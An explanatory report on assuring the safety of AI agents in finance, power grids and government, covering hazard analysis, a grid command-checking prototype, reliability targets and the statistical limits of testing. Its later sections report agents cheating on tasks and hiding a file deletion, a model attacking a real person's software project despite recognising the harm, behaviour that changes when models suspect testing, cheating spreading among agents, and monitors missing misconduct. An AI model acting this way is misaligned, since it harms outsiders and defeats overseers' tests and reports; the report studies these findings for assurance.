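# Safety assurance and limits on authority for AI agents in finance, energy grids and government

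## What are AI agents doing in finance, energy and government, and what is safety assurance?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that chooses and carries out a series of actions through tools, without a person directing each step. Banks, electricity companies and public bodies now use agents, mostly for office work, and regulators are deciding whether agents may also move money, help run a power network or settle a citizen's claim. Safety assurance means producing and checking evidence that a system's risk of harm is acceptable in a stated use. Engineers have done this for decades with aircraft, railway signals and nuclear plants, where designers specify beforehand how the equipment will respond to each condition. An agent works out its steps as it goes, so engineers need to rethink some of their existing methods before applying them to agents.

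### What an agent consists of

Most agents are built around a large language model (LLM), a system that has learned from very large amounts of text to interpret and produce language. An LLM by itself only turns text into more text, so developers make an agent by connecting it to other components. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance that six agencies from five countries issued in May 2026, lists these components as tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. A tool is any software the model can call on, such as a search engine, a customer database or a bank's payment interface. Memory keeps a record of earlier steps or earlier days. The planning workflow breaks a goal into smaller tasks and revises them as results come in.

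An agent also needs permissions, meaning the accounts, records and systems its credentials let it use. Permissions largely determine how much harm a mistake can do. A model that can double-book a room when connected to a meeting calendar can pay a fraudster when connected to a company's bank account.

These parts work in a loop. A trigger, such as an incoming email, starts the agent. The model reads the situation and picks an action, a tool carries it out, and the result returns to the model as text, which it uses to pick the next action. The loop continues until the goal is met or something stops it. Goals can be loose. One example from the Australian Signals Directorate, "minimise downtime for this server", leaves the method open. Some agents also create other agents and give them parts of the task.

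AI agents can handle an ordinary invoice differently from chatbots and older automation. Suppose a supplier bills a company for £4,200 when the purchase order was for £4,000. A fixed-rule program detects the difference and puts the invoice in a queue for a clerk. A chatbot, given both documents, can explain to the clerk why they might differ. An agent can search the company's mailbox, find a message in which the buyer agreed to pay £200 for faster delivery, correct the record and release the payment. It may still release the payment if that message is forged.

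The fixed-rule program is the least capable of these and by far the easiest to check. Much industrial control still uses such programs, written in ladder logic, a notation that sets out a controller's rules as rows of switches and conditions. An engineer can read every row, and the same inputs always produce the same command. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance led by the US cyber-security agency CISA, explains that engineers usually build some randomness into an LLM's output. An LLM agent that receives the same invoice twice may therefore process it in two different ways.

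In an electricity control centre, an agent might read a request to take a transmission line out of service for repair, compare it with other outages planned for that day, look up the operating procedure and warn a reviewer of any clash. In a benefits office, an agent might take in a disability claim, ask the applicant for a missing medical record, check the stated income against tax data and draft a decision. Whether the agent also sends the decision depends on its permissions.

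### Deployment by late 2026

Of the three sectors, finance has the best data on agent use. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), published on 26 October, reports a survey run jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority. Of the 196 firms that responded, 105 completed the full questionnaire, which asked detailed questions about agents. Of those 105, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). The firms also reported how much independence they allow their agents. A firm can appear in several rows of the table because it may run several kinds of agent.

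| What the agents do | Share of firms in the full survey (DIGIT) |
| --- | --- |
| Support a person's decision | 80% |
| Execute actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy: a person must approve certain actions | 22% |
| Start and execute actions with little real-time human involvement | 2% |

Two per cent of 105 firms is about two firms. The 46% matters as much, because it means nearly half of these firms already let agents carry out some tasks, though only within set bounds. Coding and office productivity agents are the most common, and 16% of firms use agents for automated customer communications. No more than 9% expected to have agents executing trades, initiating payments or approving outcomes for customers, even counting plans for the coming year. For now, industry leaders JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its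 own, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*.

These figures are self-reported and come from a small sample, and firms with more AI to describe may have been more likely to finish the long questionnaire. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, published in April 2026 by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, gives a lower figure from a wider survey of 628 organisations, including 203 fintechs (technology-led financial firms) and 149 traditional institutions. It found that 52% of financial firms were adopting agentic AI, with 29% still piloting it and 23% at the stages the survey classed as scaling or transforming. Adoption was higher among fintechs (57%) than among traditional institutions (45%). The gap between this 52% and the other survey's 80% is probably due partly to the months between the surveys and partly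 to differences in who responded, and neither figure should be treated as a count of the whole industry.

Payments by agents are at an earlier stage. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (July 2026) lists them as an emerging use and reports that firms are unsure who is liable when an agent makes a wrong payment and what counts as a customer's consent.

The most fully described agent system in daily use on electricity networks belongs to the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which coordinates reliability for much of the western United States. Owners of power plants and lines file more than 700 new requests a day with CAISO to take equipment out of service, and about 3,000 outages are active at any time. Reviewing one day's outages takes analysts around 40 hours in total. Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* describes a set of agents, now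 in production, that share this work. One writes a nightly report on the next day's outages and marks anomalies. Another answers questions about operating procedures, with citations, and a third monitors critical outages and raises alerts as conditions change. The system analyses more than 500 requests in under eight minutes a night, and human reviewers make the final decision.

Khuhro is an executive at OATI, which built the system with CAISO, and the account includes speeds but no error rates, so it doesn't show how often the agents miss a conflict between outages. The move from pilot to production was at least cautious. According to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*, OATI trained the models on past outages and operating procedures and wrote synthetic test cases, and then grid operators tested four agents one at a time. They tested them this way because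 such models can hallucinate, or produce plausible but false statements, and CAISO did not want to discover this in a finished system.

Outside California, much of the work is research or plain forecasting. At the same conference panel that Khuhro reports, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory presented a design in which agents fetch grid data, call conventional power-flow software and then rerun the analysis on any action they recommend. Its researcher said that without this scaffolding, models invent categories of data or reply in the wrong query language. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US Energy Department's Genesis Mission is funding AI tools for grid operations and real-time operator support. Utilities also use AI to rank maintenance jobs and forecast demand, but *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) found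 that uneven or unauditable outputs hold back wider use. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done.

The kind of AI used also depends on how close it is to the physical equipment. Operational technology (OT) means the computers and devices that monitor and control equipment such as generators, breakers and valves. According to CISA, the layers closest to that equipment mainly use predictive models, which detect failing parts or odd readings. LLMs typically run further from the equipment, in the business network, and may work on data exported from the OT layers.

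Government is the hardest sector to measure because its published figures often count agents together with other AI. The US Department of Veterans Affairs counted 367 AI systems in an inventory described in *VA inventory report reveals 367 AI systems operating in healthcare* (Oliverio, 2026). They range from clinical tools to systems that help process benefits, and the total doesn't show how many act on their own. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed 130 central banks and other financial regulators and found that 33% were piloting AI of any kind, whether or not it was an agent, and 18% were scaling it, most often for supervisory work such as market surveillance.

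The Bank of England has 2,000 AI agents in use across 5,800 employees and expects to have 5,000, according to Technology Record's *Agentic AI marks new operational phase for financial services*. That is about one agent for every three employees, so most are presumably small office helpers rather than systems that decide cases. Tom Pepper, security lead at the UK's AI Security Institute, said in a February interview with Horton (2026), in *Agentic AI raises national resilience questions for governments and enterprises*, that agents are beginning to make decisions without continuous oversight and that these deployments are early.

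### The vocabulary of safety

Safety assurance starts from hazards, which are states of a system that can lead to harm but don't always do so. An overloaded power line, for example, may cool down again or may sag into a tree and black out a town. If a bank releases a payment to the wrong party, it may be able to recall the money before it is lost. In the benefits office, the hazard might be a file that wrongly lists a claimant as ineligible, and the harm would be the weeks the person then spends without income. Looking for hazards lets an assessor act before anyone is harmed.

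Reliability is how consistently a system does what its users require of it, over a stated period or number of uses. Security is the protection of information and systems against intrusion and misuse, and specialists usually divide it into confidentiality, integrity and availability. Both affect safety, but neither is the same as safety. If a nightly outage report fails to arrive, that is a reliability failure, but it is harmless if the analysts can do the review by hand. The invoice agent could run all year without a crash or a break-in and still pay the wrong supplier because it misread an email. In the interview with Horton, Jay Bangle, chief technology officer of the consultancy TPXimpact, made a related distinction between cyber resilience, which concerns breaches, outages and recovery, and digital resilience, which concerns uptime. AI adds the question of whether the system's behaviour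 stays within acceptable bounds and whether it fails safely when it meets something unexpected.

The word "safety" means different things in different sectors. Engineers who work with OT mean physical safety, because the equipment they work with controls dams, wastewater treatment and road traffic, and can injure people. Their formal term is functional safety, the discipline that keeps control equipment from causing physical harm when something fails, and CISA's guidance uses "safety" only in this sense. A bank's payment agent controls no physical equipment. People in finance and government count other things as harm, chiefly financial loss, wrongful decisions and loss of a service that people depend on.

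From here on, "safety" covers all of these harms, including physical ones, while "functional safety" keeps its narrow engineering meaning. This wider definition makes risks harder to compare. Engineers can compare two designs by the injuries each is expected to cause, but there is no agreed unit for comparing a burn with lost savings or a refused pension. Any judgement that a risk is "acceptable" is therefore partly a judgement about values.

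### What assurance has to settle

Four questions need answers before anyone can call an agent safe enough for a stated use. The first is what could go wrong. For the invoice agent, the list would include a forged email, a misread amount and a duplicate payment, but it would also have to include problems that start outside the agent. DIGIT reports that in the British survey, outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms rated highly material, up from 35% two years earlier, and the three largest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79% of such relationships. A fault at one supplier could therefore affect many firms on the same day.

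The next step is to decide how often each of those events can be tolerated. A rate of zero is rarely achievable, and small rates add up. If an agent that handled 700 outage requests a day misjudged one in a thousand, it would make about five errors a week, or some 250 a year. That might be acceptable if each error sent a reviewer a needless warning, but not if each one switched off a line that a hospital relied on. The tolerable rate therefore depends on the action and its consequences, and a single score for the whole agent hides those differences.

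Assurance also has to specify what the agent may do alone. The same software can draft a payment for a clerk, release payments up to a certain size, or release any payment. Evidence that justifies letting it draft payments would fall far short of justifying letting it release any payment. The survey's breakdown by degree of autonomy is therefore more informative than its headline adoption figure.

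Last, somebody must be able to stop the agent. The person assigned to do this needs to notice the problem, understand it, and have the time and power to act. A shortage of staff alone can make this impossible. In *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, Will (2026) reported that, after workforce cuts, an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture called it "untenable" to keep a human in the loop, meaning a person who checks what the AI produces. If an agency's safety argument relies on human checks that it can no longer carry out, it has lost part of its evidence even though the software has not changed.

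## Why does proof that an agent works not prove that it is safe?

Benchmark scores, successful pilots and the speed of California's outage agents are all functionality evidence, meaning evidence that an agent completes its intended tasks. Safety evidence has to show that the hazards an assessor has identified stay rare in the conditions where the agent will work, including broken sensors, forged documents and requests that the test writers didn't anticipate.

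Suppose the invoice agent's developer runs it on 1,000 past invoices and it handles every one correctly. If none of those invoices came with a forged email, an agent that pays every forger could still get a perfect score, and testing it on more invoices of the same sort would not reveal the problem. The score may also leave out what the agent did along the way. If the test checks only whether the right supplier received the right sum, an agent could pass while copying the supplier's bank details to an outside address.

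An agent can also be safe but of little use. One that forwards every invoice to a clerk will never pay the wrong party, but it saves nobody any work. Inaction can also be unsafe. A benefits agent that never issues a decision leaves claimants without income, and a grid agent that never acts can leave a line overloaded. Because caution alone doesn't make an agent safe, developers need to know which actions are dangerous and under what conditions.

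*A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) reports separate measures of usefulness and safety for an assistant in a transmission network's control room. The assistant completed 93.7% of its tasks. Separate software around the model enforced four safety rules, which held in all 1,416 benchmark runs across four LLMs. When the researchers removed that software, the same model carried out every action that should have waited for a person's approval. A buyer could not have known from the completion rate alone whether the rules were in place.

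### Working back from the hazard

If task scores don't supply safety evidence, assessors need another way to decide what to look for. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding dangerous behaviour in a design and writing safety requirements to prevent it. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains that engineers need it because accidents can happen even when every component does what its designers specified. In one of its examples, a car-hire company in Washington state fitted an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. The device worked as designed, but when customers took the cars on ferries, the ferries' movement triggered it, and the disabled cars blocked the decks. NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in a similar way. Its legs produced false touchdown signals as they unfolded, the software requirements did not mention this,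 and the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) sets out the method in four steps. First, analysts name the losses and hazards they want to prevent. Next, they draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands to whom and what information comes back. Then they list the unsafe control actions, commands (or missing commands) that would lead to a hazard in a particular context. Finally, they work out how each one could happen, for example through a late sensor reading or a forged work order.

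According to Leveson and Thomas, a command can be unsafe in only four ways. All four apply to an agent that opens and closes breakers, the switches that connect a power line to the network or cut it off.

| How a command can be unsafe | Example for the switching agent | Hazard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The controller does not give it | The agent does not open the breaker after a line falls across a road | People can touch a live wire |
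| The controller gives it | The agent opens the breaker while the parallel line is out for repair | The remaining lines overload |
| The controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent disconnects a hospital's main supply before connecting the backup | The hospital loses power |
| The controller stops it too soon or continues it too long | The agent stops isolating a line while a crew is still working on it | The crew is in contact with a live line |

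The last row covers only commands that have a duration, such as keeping a line isolated.

Opening a breaker prevents harm when the line has fallen but causes it when the parallel line is out, so Leveson and Thomas want every entry to state the context, the controller, the command, how it is unsafe and the hazard it leads to. Analysts can then turn each entry into a requirement. For example, the agent must not open a breaker unless the remaining lines can carry the load, and must not reconnect a line until the crew's leader has confirmed that everyone is clear. Engineers can test such requirements directly, whereas a benchmark that counts completed switching jobs might never check them.

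STPA is a worst-case method. An unsafe command stays on the list even if a safeguard would probably catch it, because the safeguard might fail. The list therefore shows what to prevent, but doesn't include an estimate of how often a particular agent will do it. Leveson and Thomas describe their four categories as provably complete, but analysts still have to think of the contexts in which a command would be unsafe. The car-hire company, for example, evidently didn't consider ferries. The handbook also reports that STPA found more accident causes than older methods in every comparison made, but Leveson and Thomas promote the method, so that claim deserves some caution.

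### TwinGridShield: a safety check and its test

In the breaker example, the requirement that the remaining lines can carry the load is simple enough for a program to enforce. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) describes a prototype that does this for an LLM agent on a power network. The agent only proposes commands, and the program releases or blocks them. This is a form of runtime authorisation, which means checking each proposed action against set limits just before the system carries it out.

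The agent can propose to change a generator's output, open a line, disconnect some of the demand or do nothing. TwinGridShield checks that the command has a valid format. It then applies the command to a "network twin", a mathematical model of the grid in its current state, and calculates where the power would flow. The network must stay connected, no line may carry more than its rating (the most power it can safely carry), generators must stay within their limits, and disconnected demand must stay within a set limit. If the command fails any of these checks, TwinGridShield blocks it and sends a list of the limits the command would have broken to a person or a separately certified controller.

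Rafy writes the current state of the grid as *x*, the proposed action as *a*, the twin's prediction as *f̂(x, a)* and the set of safe states as *S*. The program releases a correctly formatted command only if *f̂(x, a)* lies in *S*. No released command can then take the grid outside *S* if every command passes through the check, the equipment obeys only released commands and the twin predicts the grid exactly. Good engineering can secure the first two conditions, but no model predicts a real grid exactly.

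For the main experiment, Rafy used a standard teaching network with 14 connection points, five generators and 20 lines. A random process, rather than an LLM, proposed the commands. Rafy set it to choose an unsafe command 84% of the time in 500 simulated attack trials and 6% of the time in 500 normal trials. The attack trials produced 421 unsafe commands. A format check alone let all 421 through, a filter for suspicious wording let 210 through, and TwinGridShield let none through. TwinGridShield also blocked no safe commands in the normal trials.

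Rafy counted zero unsafe releases in 500 trials but does not present this as strong evidence of safety. Counting mistakes requires labels for which commands are unsafe, and Rafy took those labels from the same grid model, with the same line ratings and limits, that the program used for its check. If the model was wrong about a line, the label was wrong in the same way, and the error could not appear in the count. According to Rafy, the result shows that the program correctly applies the rule written into it, not that the rule would keep a real grid safe. Rafy chose the 84% figure rather than measuring it, so it does not indicate how easily an attacker could mislead an actual LLM.

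In a second experiment, the program checked the commands against its original model, while Rafy labelled them using a grid that differed from that model. The table gives the share of truly unsafe commands that the program released.

| Size of the error | Load measurements wrong by up to this much, in either direction | Real line ratings lower than modelled by this much |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
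| 5% | 1.94% | 10.24% |
| 10% | 4.02% | 16.85% |
| 20% | 5.63% | 30.09% |

When real ratings were 20% below the modelled ones, the program released about three in ten of the commands it was meant to stop. Errors in load measurements did less damage because some were too high and others too low, so they partly cancelled out. The modelled ratings were all too high, which made unsafe commands look safe. Rafy regards this experiment as the main evidence about robustness, and it is much more informative than the zero result.

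An operator could allow for such errors by making the program assume lower ratings than the records show. It would then release fewer unsafe commands but also block some safe ones. Rafy calls this trade-off a matter of operating policy. The experiment doesn't show how large the margin should be, because Rafy made up the line ratings for the test. A utility would have to find out how far its recorded ratings differ from what its lines can carry. The prototype also handles only one command at a time, and its simplified calculation leaves out voltage, cascading failures and outdated records of which lines are connected. In STPA terms, the prototype mainly covers commands that are dangerous when given. It can block a command to open a breaker, but it can't open one that the agent has wrongly left closed.

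Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, notes that accidents often occur when a controller's model of the process is incorrect. The danger grows when several safeguards share one model. If a utility's agent, its authorisation check and its test suite all take line ratings from the same database, one wrong entry can cause all three to fail. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

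### What task scores leave out

TwinGridShield judges a command by its predicted effect and ignores how the agent arrived at it. Office work often has no equation for predicting an action's effect, so assessors have to examine the agent's conduct, much of which task scores can hide.

The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker includes a measure of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. For each of 20 models, it gives the average share of runs with cheating across 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that an agent counted as cheating if it tampered with the scoring, reached a goal in a way that undermined it, or crossed a boundary it should have respected. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was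 still using and did not report the deletion.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, the highest rate that Faisal gives. A firm choosing between models by task success could miss this difference. It might even prefer the model that cheats more, since unnoticed cheating counts as success.

Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, measured how much cheating can inflate a score. On a set of 23 cybersecurity tasks, 22 models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but only 26.1% of the time without cheating. Under the strictest instructions, which threatened automatic failure, the rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, though four models cheated more. Kouremetis also cites an earlier audit in which the US standards agency NIST found cheating in only 0.3% of one benchmark's logs. Estimates evidently depend a lot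 on the models, the tasks and how closely the auditors look.

A bank can't use Gray Swan's percentages to estimate how often an agent would cheat on its daily payments, because the 25 scenarios are not a sample of a bank's work. If the lowest rate did apply, an agent with 700 jobs a day would cheat on five or six of them, though most of those cheats might be harmless shortcuts. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the view that such behaviour points to worse problems where the stakes are higher. The tracker measures cheating on ordinary tasks, so it can't confirm or refute that view.

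### Models that recognised the harm and acted anyway

More serious conduct came to light in July 2026, during cybersecurity tests at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Incident Report* says the testers had deliberately given the models open internet access and turned off some safety filters. Some agents went beyond their assignment and acted against real people and organisations. The technical report, as quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, counts 19 such instances in 122 runs of two tasks. In the worst, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a stranger's software project. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no resulting harm.

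The conditions made misconduct more likely. According to Cyber Daily, AISI had mistakenly set up tasks with no apparent solution and had not expected to need explicit instructions against deceiving outsiders. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) puts Mythos 5's share at nine of 43 runs. None of these rates predicts how often an agent in a bank or a ministry would misbehave.

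AISI's follow-up analysis in October is more relevant to assurance. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the model from just before the attack, in a simulation with no internet connection. They added as many as 16 pieces of information to the model's summary of its earlier work, which suggested or stated that the target was a real person with no part in the exercise. Then they either let the model carry on or asked it about the situation.

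After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and lay outside its task. But it still attacked in every observed run, even with all 16 edits in place. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it did so in three of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in this experiment, from both Anthropic and OpenAI, often attacked in situations where they answered that an attack would cause harm. This result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the person was real, the mismatch between answers and behaviour was clear in just three models.

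A payment agent that correctly answers whether it may pay a supplier whose bank details changed that morning has shown that it can state the rule. These experiments suggest that the answer is weak evidence of what the agent will do when an unpaid invoice keeps it from finishing its task, so assessors have to observe the action itself.

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios to see how common the behaviour was. Mythos 5 attempted the final step of an attack in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The other six did so in 8% or fewer, and two of them never did. One of those two, GPT-5.5, mostly gave practical obstacles as its reason for stopping, while several other models mostly reasoned that the attack was harmful or outside the task. An assessor should treat those cases differently even when the counts are equally low, since a model that stops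 only because it is stuck may continue once it becomes more capable or gains wider permissions.

### Behaviour that changes under test

Evidence from pre-deployment tests is useful only if the agent behaves the same way in the tests as it will once deployed. If the agent can recognise a test and behaves differently when it does, the results may be misleading. Repeating the test will not fix this, because more runs only give a more precise measure of how the agent behaves when it believes it is being tested.

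The error can go in either direction. A model that believes its surroundings are simulated may do things it would avoid in reality, which makes it look more dangerous than it is. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% figure is hard to interpret. A model that suspects its conduct is being tested may instead behave better than usual. Mythos 5 raised that suspicion in its written reasoning in only 2% of runs. Later Anthropic models raised it much more often and attacked far less. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether those models had become better behaved or better at spotting the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the explanation.

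This evidence comes from cybersecurity exercises, and the researchers do not claim that it extends to other work. They also inferred what the models suspected from the models' written reasoning and answers, which may not reflect what drives their behaviour. Still, a clean test result is weaker evidence of safety when the model often mentions being tested.

Agents can also behave differently in groups. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six models and 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Testing agents one at a time, as the grid operators in California did, would not reveal cheating that spreads once agents start to share work.

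### How far realistic tests and operating data help

Developers and operators can reasonably reply that they can make the tests more like the work, and then learn from the work itself. A bank can run an agent on live invoices while a clerk makes the actual payments, compare their decisions, and add forged emails to what the agent receives. For a check like TwinGridShield, a utility can measure its lines and replace Rafy's invented errors with ones based on those measurements. These steps help most with ordinary faults, such as misread amounts, stale records and poor measurements, because they are frequent enough to show up and don't depend on how the agent interprets its situation.

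They help less when an agent recognizes that it is being tested. In April 2026 AISI reported that an agent in a sandbox, a closed test environment, had identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its operators was, despite measures to prevent this. Trials on live work avoid much of this problem because the invoices are real, but an agent may be able to notice that its payments never go through. Tests also cannot cover every attack, because testers can include only the tricks that somebody has thought of, and attackers will look for others.

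Operating data has the great advantage of coming from real use rather than an imitation of it, and it can quickly correct a bad estimate. Leveson and Thomas give the example of an aircraft battery whose manufacturer expected cells to vent once in ten million flight hours. Two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. The correction came quickly, but from aircraft already in service. For the rarest and worst failures, a clean record also has to be very long before it is meaningful statistical evidence of safety.

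Somebody also has to find the failures in the records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 test transcripts for cases of its models breaking into outside systems. The search found three incidents but missed a fourth because it overlooked a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity. This is reassuring about gross misconduct, but few banks or agencies could search on that scale. Subtler conduct is harder to find because a model may write down a plausible excuse as it acts. Järviniemi and colleagues note that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in a separate incident for that reason. AISI treats its figures for cheating as minimums because the LLM that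 reads the transcripts may overlook some cases.

Safety also depends on how quickly someone notices a problem. AISI's agents were active from 25 July, and its security team noticed the unusual data transfers on 28 July. A draft report can still be corrected after three days, but by then it is often too late to recover a fraudulent payment, and a switching error on a power grid can black out a town within seconds.

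Operating data also covers only what the agent has had permission to do. An agent that spent five years drafting payments for a clerk to check would have a thorough record of its drafts, including the ones the clerk corrected, but no record of releasing money on its own.

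## How reliable must an agent be, and how much testing can show it?

A bank that wants its invoice agent to release payments must decide how often the agent may pay the wrong party. This limit is a reliability threshold, the highest failure rate the bank accepts for a given kind of action, stated per action, per demand or per hour. Safety engineers have an established method for choosing these thresholds. Checking whether an agent meets them is harder, and testing alone cannot show that it meets the lowest ones.

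### From tolerable risk to a target rate

Engineers start by asking how much risk of a given harm people will tolerate. *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), covers sites with major accident hazards and divides risks into three regions. The highest risks are unacceptable, the lowest are broadly acceptable, and those in between are tolerable only if the operator has made them as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

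The target rate depends on how far the present risk exceeds the tolerable one. According to HSE, analysts estimate how often a hazard would occur and how bad it would be, work out how much they must reduce the risk, and divide that reduction among the safeguards. Suppose a utility expects its switching agent to propose cutting off a hospital about once a year, and will tolerate one such outage in 500 years. The program that checks the agent's commands may then fail at most once in 500 demands, where a demand is any occasion when a safeguard has to act.

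IEC 61508, the main international standard for functional safety, groups reliability targets into four safety integrity levels (SILs), each ten times stricter than the one before. Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels an overview of system design risk analysis* gives the range for each level.

| Level | Dangerous failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour of continuous operation |
| --- | --- | --- |
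| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

The per-demand column is for safeguards that are needed about once a year or less, such as an emergency shutdown. The hourly column is for those that act more often or continuously. One dangerous failure in 100,000 hours is about one every 11 years. A level applies to a single safety function, so the utility would assign SIL 2 to the program that checks the switching commands, not to the whole agent.

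The standard covers electrical and electronic control equipment, and has no band for errors such as wrongly refusing someone a pension. It is unclear whether any regulator in finance, energy or government has set a comparable number for AI agents. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) suggests that an organisation could choose its own minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent from a pilot into production.

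Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, point out that IEC 61508 gives a safety function a numerical target but doesn't require the function's developers to demonstrate that the software part meets it. The standard recommends development methods instead. They knew of very few cases in which a developer had shown assessors adequate evidence that the software met its target.

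### What a clean test record can show

The best result a test can produce is no failures at all, and a short calculation shows how much that is worth. Let *p* be the chance of failure on each trial and *n* the number of independent trials. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

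(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so the limit is:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

Completing 500 runs without a failure shows only that an agent's failure rate is probably below 0.6%. TwinGridShield released no unsafe command in 500 attack trials, which supports no stronger claim than that, even if its grid model is accurate. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 runs without a failure. If one run fails, the total needed rises to about 47,000.

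Ladkin and Littlewood apply the same formula to the safety integrity levels. The table lists how much failure-free operation is needed to show, with 95% confidence, that a system meets the least strict failure rate in each band.

| Level | Demands without failure | Hours without failure | Time for one copy running nonstop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SIL 1 | 30 | 300,000 | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 300 | 3 million | 340 years |
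| SIL 3 | 3,000 | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 30,000 | 300 million | 34,000 years |

Thirty thousand trials is realistic for many office agents, because a developer can run hundreds of copies at once. But according to Ladkin and Littlewood, the formula holds only if the tester detects every failure and the inputs in future use have exactly the same distribution as the test inputs. The match must be exact because a single unfamiliar input can be enough to cause a failure.

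They illustrate this with a developer who assured assessors that a piece of software did not depend on GPS signals. The developer had tried to avoid such a dependency, and the software used no outside functions known to rely on GPS. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working as intended. Testing with a good signal would not have revealed the problem, however many hours the software ran without failure.

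The condition is even harder to meet for an agent that reads email. A forger who learns what the agent accepts will send more of it, which changes the mix of inputs. When an attacker chooses the inputs, there is no fixed *p* to estimate, so the 3/*n* limit is useful only for ordinary errors.

### Why testing can't show the lowest rates

Aircraft and railway systems sometimes have targets far below 1 in 10,000, and two papers from 1993 explain why testing can't confirm them. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system that is allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour missions. Its average time to failure would be about 10 billion hours. A tester running one copy could expect to wait more than a million years for a failure, and a tester running 10,000 copies at once could expect to wait 114 years.

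Butler and Finelli also examined the common shortcut of fixing each bug as it appears and projecting the improvement forward. They fitted a trend to the data for each of six programs from an earlier experiment. For one program, the trend reached the target only after 23 bugs were removed. Finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years, because each fix makes the next bug rarer and so harder to find.

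*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports the same diminishing returns in tests of a command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

They also worked out what an observer who starts with no other knowledge should conclude from a period without failures. If a system has run for a time *t₀* without failing, the chance that it lasts a further time *t* is:

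*t₀* / (*t₀* + *t*)

Setting *t* equal to *t₀* gives one half, so after 1,000 failure-free hours, the observer should give even odds that the system will last another 1,000. To give even odds on a billion hours, the observer would need to have seen a billion failure-free hours. Other evidence, such as a simple design or a good record with similar products, can raise confidence further. But Littlewood and Strigini calculate that an observer who tests for 1,000 hours and wants even odds on a million must have already believed, before the test began, that the system would last roughly a million hours.

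Littlewood and Strigini show why aviation has such extreme targets. Even at one catastrophic failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at SIL 4, but also states that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way.

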